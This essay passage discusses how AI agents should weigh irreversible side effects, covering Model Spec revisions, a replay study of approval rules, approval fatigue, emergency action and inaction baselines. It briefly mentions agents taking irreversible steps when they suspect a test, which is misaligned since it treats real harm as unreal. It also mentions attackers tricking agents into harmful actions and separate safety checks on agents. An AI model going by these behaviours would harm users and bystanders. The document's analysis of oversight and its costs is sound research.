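OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes an October 2026 revision that reorganized the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the revision moved the section on side effects from the highest level of authority, which nobody using the model can override, to a level that users can override. He regrets the change, though an AI model he consulted thought it made no practical difference. The change could matter for people other than the user, because a user may reasonably accept the risk of losing their own files but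 cannot accept a risk on behalf of strangers. The document's other rules against causing harm still apply in these cases.

Under one related instruction that remains at the highest level, the model should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if it seems to be in a simulation or a test. The 2025 version contained almost the same instruction. An agent that took irreversible steps whenever it suspected a test could do real damage if its suspicion were wrong.

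Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar advice for long tasks that a model carries out alone. The model should look for ways to keep working without constantly stopping to ask questions, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But it should take special care with destructive actions, because a pause for human approval is usually most worthwhile just before one.

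### What caution about irreversible steps costs

Asking for approval works only if the person reads the request. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when different rules would have triggered a request for approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their reversibility-based rule would have triggered 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run. A simpler rule, which required approval before every change, would have triggered 1,895. Judging reversibility therefore did not reduce the number of requests.

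In 29 runs, an attacker had tricked the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. Their rule would have stopped that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but all 11 extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks of information.

At 1.6 requests per run, someone who gives an agent 50 tasks a day would have to answer 80 requests. The 2025 *Model Spec* warns that asking about trivial actions could teach users to confirm all requests automatically, which would include the dangerous ones. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, go through a separate check before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A check that runs without the user can save their attention for the few steps that are both hard to reverse and potentially serious. Reversibility alone is a poor guide to those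 steps, since a thank-you note is usually harmless even though it can't be unsent, and a ten-minute power cut can kill a hospital patient even though the power can be restored.

Delay can also make harm permanent. If the server room will overheat in 20 minutes and the engineer takes 30 minutes to reply, asking first means losing the servers. The agent needs advance permission for emergency measures, such as shutting down less important machines. The 2025 *Model Spec* tells models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. This default is sensible for a chatbot but could be dangerous for an agent controlling a running process.

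An inaction baseline can hide side effects, as in the earlier case of a self-driving car that would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better baseline, such as continuing to follow the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

Option value can favour acting early as well as waiting. In the 1970s, governments that waited for stronger evidence about chlorofluorocarbons avoided the cost of replacing them unnecessarily. But the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades, so each year of waiting added damage that nobody could quickly undo. An early phase-out would have been easier to reverse, because manufacturers could have resumed production if the warnings were wrong.
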